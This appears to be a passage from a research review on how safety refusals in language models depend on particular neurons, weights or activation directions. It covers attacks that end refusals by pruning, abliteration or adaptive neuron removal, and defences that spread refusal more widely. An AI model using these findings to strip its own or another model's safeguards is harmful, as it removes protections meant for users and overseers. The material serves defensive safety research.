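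Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds mainly to borderline or redundant neurons. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier can rely on either one, so the list of neurons can differ between seeds even when the information is nearly the same.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) shows a similar effect for toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers repeated their search with different examples, the selected connections overlapped by only 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for toxicity. But the activation changes they built from these connections had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, and reduced the unwanted behaviour by similar amounts. Averaging over many connections made the choice of any one less important. Two sets of components can therefore have similar effects even when their overlap is low.

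### Pruning the supposed safety components

Comparing damage to the supposed safety components with damage to others is a more direct test. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* did this with LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images. The researchers first pruned the model with Wanda and labelled its replies to 420 harmful inputs:

| | Coherent refusals | Harmful answers | Broken text |
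|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| 20% removed | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| 30% removed | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| 50% removed | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |

Pruning the model to 50% sparsity cut its refusals by almost half. It still gave fewer harmful answers than before pruning, but only because its text was so often incoherent.

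The researchers then ranked the model's components by how much each affected the choice between refusing and complying. The components were whole attention blocks, whole feed-forward blocks, and the projector, which passes image information to the language model. They pruned half of the weights in the top 30 components, and compared this with pruning 30 random ones or the 51 that hadn't made the top 30:

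| Components pruned to 50% sparsity | Coherent refusals | Harmful answers | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 supposed safety components | 32.5% | 65.4% | 2.1% |
| 30 random components (average of ten draws) | 32.6% | 65.2% | 2.2% |
| The other 51 components | 27.7% | 59.7% | 12.6% |

Pruning the supposed safety components reduced refusals no more than pruning random ones. Refusals fell by 6.5 points when 30 components were pruned and by 11.3 points when 51 were, or about 0.22 points per component in both cases, as we would expect if safety were spread fairly evenly across the blocks. But with 51 components pruned, the model replaced the lost refusals with broken text rather than harmful answers, so most of that loss reflects general damage.

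The experiment is a weak test of whether safety sits in a small region of the model. The researchers pruned the 30 components but didn't delete them, so a few crucial weights could have survived. If the random draws came from all 81 components, each would have included about 11 of the supposed safety components on average, making the two results more alike. With 420 inputs, sampling error alone could hide a difference of four or five points.

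The unpruned model also refused only 39% of harmful inputs, so it isn't a good guide to a model that refuses nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that safety in these models is "neither fully localized nor fully diffuse".

By contrast, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that deleting 50 selected neurons from Qwen3-4B, a text model, caused a 64% drop in how strongly it favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin an agreement. Those neurons made up 0.014% of the total in the model's feed-forward blocks. Deleting 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the preference by 0.2%.

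The most common change, however, was from a stock refusal to a warning about harm, so the model still treated many of these requests as harmful. The 50 neurons may control how the model phrases a refusal more than whether it detects harm. The tests also used very few prompts. In one test, the model complied with 12 of the 14 requests it had previously refused.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they tested different models and damaged parts of different sizes in different ways. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and a few of them could be essential without making the whole block unusually sensitive to pruning.

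Models also differ in how widely the parts involved in refusal are spread. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for attention heads that contribute to a direction shared by safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge. In Llama and Qwen models, the strongest heads were in the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma, they were scattered between 12% and 60% of the way through the layers. This fits the earlier circuit experiment by Kasliwal and colleagues, in which the choice of components mattered much less in Gemma than in Llama.

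### Which versions of the two hypotheses can both be true?

Each hypothesis has a strong version and a weak one:

| | Small and separable | Spread and entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version | A small set of weights contains all of the safety training and does nothing else | Any change that ends refusals costs a similar amount of ability |
| Weak version | Removing a small set of weights can end refusals and spare most abilities | Refusing uses many weights, most of which other abilities need too |

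The strong versions of the two hypotheses contradict each other, and neither fits the evidence well. In Llama 2, the weights with the highest safety scores were also essential for general ability, which the first hypothesis can't easily explain. But removing a carefully chosen 3% of the same model's weights ended refusals with much less loss of general ability, which the second can't explain.

The weak versions of these claims are compatible. Suppose a model uses 1,000 weights to refuse. It also uses 990 of them for other tasks, because they help it understand requests and write replies. The other ten only pass on the decision to refuse. Removing those ten ends refusals and leaves most other abilities intact, while removing many of the 990 damages both refusal and other abilities.

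This model would also produce many of the search results. Different harmful requests would rely on different members of the 990, so the regions researchers found would overlap only partly. Excluding the weights needed for general ability would remove most of that overlap. Further training on maths or on harmful answers would change many of the same weights, because both require the model to understand requests and write replies.

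If the example is right, the ten weights should appear in every region, even after the general-ability weights are removed. Researchers could delete only the weights still shared by all ten regions in Li and colleagues' study, and compare the effect with that of deleting an equal number found in only one region. If the shared weights control refusal of every kind of harmful request, the model has a small common bottleneck. If deleting weights from one region affects only requests like those used to find it, safety depends on several small regions. Li and colleagues measured how much the regions overlap but didn't test what the shared weights do.

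## Can safety be made more robust to weight changes?

Safety can be made more robust to some kinds of weight changes. Developers can train a model to keep refusing after it loses the neurons it relied on most, or they can adapt the modification itself to preserve safety, for example by using safety data to choose merging weights or by calibrating pruning on refusals. Both strategies have preserved refusals in tests. But in some studies ordinary extra safety training produced most of the gain, and in others part of the gain came from the model refusing more requests of every kind. None of the studies below tested a defended model after merging or fact editing.

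### Training a model to refuse without its main safety neurons

If removing a few neurons can end refusals, then training a model to refuse without those neurons should give it other ways to refuse. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko built Addition by Subtraction on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Find the feed-forward neurons whose activations differ most between closely matched harmful and harmless requests, and freeze them.
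2. Switch off the highest-ranked fifth of these neurons.
3. Run preference training on pairs of safer and less safe replies, switching off another fifth at regular intervals until all of them are off.
4. Switch the original neurons back on.

The finished model has its old safety neurons and, if the training worked, new ones that can do the same job. Switching the old neurons off gradually matters because losing them all at once damages general ability and leaves little safe behaviour to build on.

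The researchers tested four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The table's first three columns show StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer. The last column shows the share of harmful requests the models answered when the requests were rewritten in ten styles, such as slang or role-play.

| | Pruning attack used to choose the neurons | A different pruning attack | Refusal direction removed | Rewritten requests answered |
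|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

Any loss of ability was small. MMLU scores changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points, and the largest fall on any of five tests was 3.7 points. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points.

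The improvement on rewritten requests, a test that removes no neurons, suggests that the training also made the models more inclined to refuse, besides spreading refusal across more neurons. A control experiment on Gemma separates the two effects. Preference training lowered the score under the pruning attack from 0.71 to 0.52 with every neuron left on, to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, to 0.38 with all the safety neurons switched off at the start, and to 0.23 with them switched off gradually. Extra preference training therefore accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and switching off the safety neurons accounts for most of the rest.

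Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured general ability after their training but not after the attacks, so they can't rule out that broken text lowered some of the scores.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, applied a similar idea to nine text models with up to 14 billion weights. They kept the 8,000 most important refusal neurons switched off throughout training. They also switched off a random 15% of the other neurons at each token, so that refusal wouldn't move to another small group.

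Their argument for why this works treats refusal as a sum. Suppose neuron *j* adds an amount cⱼ to a refusal margin, and the model refuses as long as the margin is above zero. If an attacker removes K neurons, then:

margin left ≥ margin − √(K × sum of cⱼ²)

If four neurons each contribute 2.5 to a margin of 10, the sum of squares is 25, and removing all four can reduce the margin by √(4 × 25) = 10, leaving nothing. If 100 neurons each contribute 0.1, the sum of squares is 1, and removing four can reduce the margin by at most √(4 × 1) = 2. Randomly switching off neurons during training makes the margin fluctuate more when the sum of squares is larger, so training tends to spread the margin across many neurons. Real networks aren't simple sums, and Xie and colleagues present this as a local explanation, not a guarantee.

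An attack that removes the neurons most important for refusal made the nine original models answer between 62 and 279 of 313 harmful requests. After the training, it made them answer between 3 and 37. The researchers tested two of the models against other attacks as well:

| Harmful requests answered, out of 313 | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Qwen2.5-7B: trained | Llama-3.2-3B: original | Llama-3.2-3B: trained |
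|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Main neuron attack | 279 | 9 | 176 | 7 |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda score | 87 | 4 | 303 | 9 |
| Refusal direction removed | 299 | 289 | 133 | 17 |

After the main attack, the trained Qwen model still answered every harmless request and its maths score didn't fall, so broken text doesn't explain the result for that attack.

The last row shows a gap in the defence. Qwen still refused harmful requests after losing thousands of neurons, but not after losing one direction in its activations. Refusal can therefore be spread across many neurons and still depend on a single direction. Addition by Subtraction did protect a different Qwen model against the removal of a direction, and nobody has established why the two results differ.

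The training also did little to protect LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes images, when requests contained unsafe pictures. After the neuron attack, the trained model answered 231 of 313 requests, compared with 243 for the original.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method reduced successful attacks from 279 to 9, but most of that improvement came from additional training on refusals and harmless examples. Xie and colleagues report 21 to 38 successful attacks for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and for versions with only one kind of switching-off. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore produced at least 89% of the improvement, and the extra steps produced the rest.

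### Does safety learned during pretraining last longer?

Developers can also introduce safety earlier, during pretraining, when the model learns from large amounts of text. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this makes refusals harder to remove. They compared versions of SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, that were pretrained on different data. The safety measures applied to the data were filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational or cautionary material, labelling harmful text, and adding example refusals.

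The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after suppressing a refusal-related direction in its activations. The version with all four ingredients lost the fewest refusals of any SmolLM2 version. The version with only filtering and rewriting initially refused the largest number of harmful requests, but lost many of those refusals after the suppression. The standard SmolLM2 chat model and Llama-3.3 also lost many, while Qwen3 lost none.

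Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety based only on refusals is the most fragile. Their pretraining versions don't test this, because none had example refusals without the other ingredients. Adding refusals to the filtered and rewritten data made the model more robust. With 50 harmful requests, sampling error alone could shift a refusal rate by up to 14 points. Qwen3's result might mean its safety is unusually robust, or that the researchers suppressed the wrong direction.

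The study changed activations, not weights, so it is only indirect evidence about merging, pruning or editing. It does suggest that the variety of safety training matters as well as the amount.

### Training for rounding and random noise

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, studied damage that nobody aims at safety. They gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short refinement stage. At each step of the refinement, they nudged the weights by a small random amount *v*, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compared the errors:

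update = −step size × (error after +βv − error after −βv) / 2β × v

Here β sets the size of the nudge. Because the refinement compares errors at disturbed weights, it favours settings where the model still refuses after a small change to the weights. Suppose two settings both have an error of 1, but a typical nudge raises the error to 5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, but the refinement favours the second.

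The shares of HarmBench requests that the model answered were:

| | Original | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Again, ordinary safety training made most of the difference. Judging by the rates, the test probably used about 300 requests, so the fall from 14.7% to 12.3% is roughly seven requests and could be chance. Liu and colleagues also compared ten refinement steps with ten more steps of ordinary training, and average attack success was lower with refinement under every disturbance they tried. That makes a real but modest benefit more likely.

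### Pruning that protects refusals

The other strategy changes the modification rather than the training. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) starts with a method that chooses whole channels (inputs to a weight matrix) to skip while the model is running, depending on the prompts. This saves computation, but it can skip channels that the model needs for refusing.

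Their version stores the typical activity of each channel on harmful and on harmless prompts. When new prompts arrive, it runs a small part of them a few layers ahead and compares the resulting activity with both stored patterns. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical patterns and grows as they differ:

divergence = sum over channels of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a channel's share of the activity now, and q is its share in the stored pattern. Suppose two channels have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 on harmful prompts and 0.3 and 0.7 on harmless ones. The divergence is 0.02 from the harmful pattern and 0.19 from the harmless one, so the prompts look harmful. The method then keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts and fills the remaining places by the usual importance score. (The inequality printed in the paper does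 the reverse of what the text describes, presumably by mistake.)

With 30% of channels skipped, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 38% under the original pruning method and 32% under random pruning. The researchers report this as a 50% improvement, measured relative to the original method. The relative gain was 13% for Gemma-3-12B and apparently 37% for Qwen2.5-14B.

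### Removing weights linked to harmful replies

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pruning as a safety measure. The term "tickets" comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could do nearly as well if trained alone. Si and colleagues propose that aligned models still contain subnetworks that produce harmful replies, and that removing these makes the models safer.

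They collected safe and unsafe replies from the model and gave every weight a Wanda score on each kind, counting only the tokens of the reply. They then divided one score by the other:

(|weight| × activation size on unsafe replies) / (|weight| × activation size on safe replies)

The weight's size cancels out, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio therefore mostly identifies inputs that are more active during unsafe replies, rather than particular weights. The method removes high-scoring weights from one matrix at a time until about 3% of the weights are gone, comparing several sequences along the way.

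In Mistral-7B, refusals on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The effects on all six of the text models tested at full precision were:

| | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
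| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B variant | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Jailbreaks also succeeded less often after pruning. In Mistral-7B, the success rates of four attacks fell from 46–54% to 1–22%.

### How much of the gain is over-refusal?

Over-refusal probably explains much of the gain in Mistral-7B, where refusals of harmless requests doubled. For a rough estimate, suppose the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses anything above a cut-off, and that the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of the same width. Lowering the cut-off until the model refuses 46.0% of harmless requests would raise refusals of harmful ones from 55.7% to about 79%. The pruned model refused 93.2% of harmful requests. On these assumptions, a greater general tendency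 to refuse accounts for about 60% of the gain, and a better distinction between harmful and harmless requests accounts for the rest.

This can't be the explanation for every model, because the Llama variant gave fewer unsafe replies and also refused fewer harmless requests. Further fine-tuning had already damaged its safety training, so pruning may have partly reversed that damage.

Xie and colleagues' results show that over-refusal can make a defence look perfect. When they switched off only 1,000 neurons during training, the neuron attack on Qwen2.5-7B failed every time, but the model answered just 32.5% of harmless requests. With 8,000 neurons switched off, it answered all of them, and refusals on XSTest, a separate over-refusal test, rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%.

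Addition by Subtraction changed over-refusal by at most four in 100 harmless requests, which could easily be chance. But the 100 requests came from XSTest, and the training had included its other 150 harmless requests, so over-refusal might be higher on unfamiliar requests. Another defence in the same comparison resisted the attacks on Llama-3-8B nearly as well, but it refused 48 of the 100 requests.

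Patel and colleagues don't report over-refusal separately. On Llama 2, their method matched the unpruned model's decisions 74% of the time, compared with 62% for ordinary dynamic pruning. This suggests that the original model would also have made many of the extra refusals.

### What the defences assume about where safety is

| | Assumption | Result in its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | Refusal depends on a few neurons, and others can learn to do the same job | Switching off the chosen neurons worked much better than switching off random ones |
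| Xie and colleagues | The same, and random switching-off keeps refusal spread out | Refusal survived the loss of many more neurons, but in Qwen not the loss of one direction |
| Patel and colleagues | Channels that are active on harmful prompts include those needed for refusing | Keeping them raised refusals, but no test kept an equal number of random channels |
| Si and colleagues | Harmful behaviour occupies a small, removable part of the model | Unsafe replies fell, but the model may simply have become readier to refuse |

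The evidence for Si and colleagues' assumption is the weakest. The pruned model processed harmful prompts much as before, but harmful replies became less likely, starting with their first word, and refusals became more likely. Pruning could have this effect by shifting the choice between complying and refusing, without removing a separate subnetwork for harmful behaviour.

Liu and colleagues found that the layers where noise or rounding did most harm to safety weren't consistently those with the highest pruning-style importance scores. Deleting a part of the model can seriously damage safety even when small errors in that part do little harm, so a method that protects "the safety weights" against one kind of change may not protect them against another.

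### Accidental damage and adaptive attacks

Accidental damage comes from changes made for some other purpose, such as saving memory. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and looks for a change that defeats it. Suppose refusal fails only if a model loses ten particular weights. Removing 3% of the weights at random would remove all ten less than once in a quadrillion attempts, but an attacker who could find them would need to remove only those ten. Good results against random damage are therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand deliberate attacks.

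Liu and colleagues tested only accidental damage. Patel and colleagues used adversarial prompts, but not ones written to fool this defence. An attacker might be able to word a harmful request so that the channel activity it produces looks harmless, and the method would then skip the channels it is supposed to protect.

The two studies that switch off neurons during training also tested their defenses against stronger attacks. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repeated the pruning attack on the defended models with three times the usual number of rounds. Scores rose from 0.11–0.33 to 0.25–0.39, still well below those of the undefended models. Xie and colleagues searched again for the most important neurons after each round of removal. They had to remove 8,004 neurons to weaken refusal in the defended Qwen model as much as removing 183 did in the original. With 10,191 neurons removed, the defended model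 still answered only 39 of 313 harmful requests.

These attackers adapt only by removing more neurons. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko place fine-tuning outside the scope of their defence.

Resistance to targeted removal doesn't guarantee resistance to merging either. Averaging with a model that never learned to refuse halves every weight change made by safety training, so in the simple sum above, a margin of 10 falls to 5 whether four neurons or 100 contribute to it. A larger margin would help, and ordinary safety training may be enough to provide one. To test whether spreading refusal across more neurons adds any further protection, researchers could merge each of three models with the same unsafe model: the original, one with ordinary extra safety training, and one trained with its safety neurons switched off.
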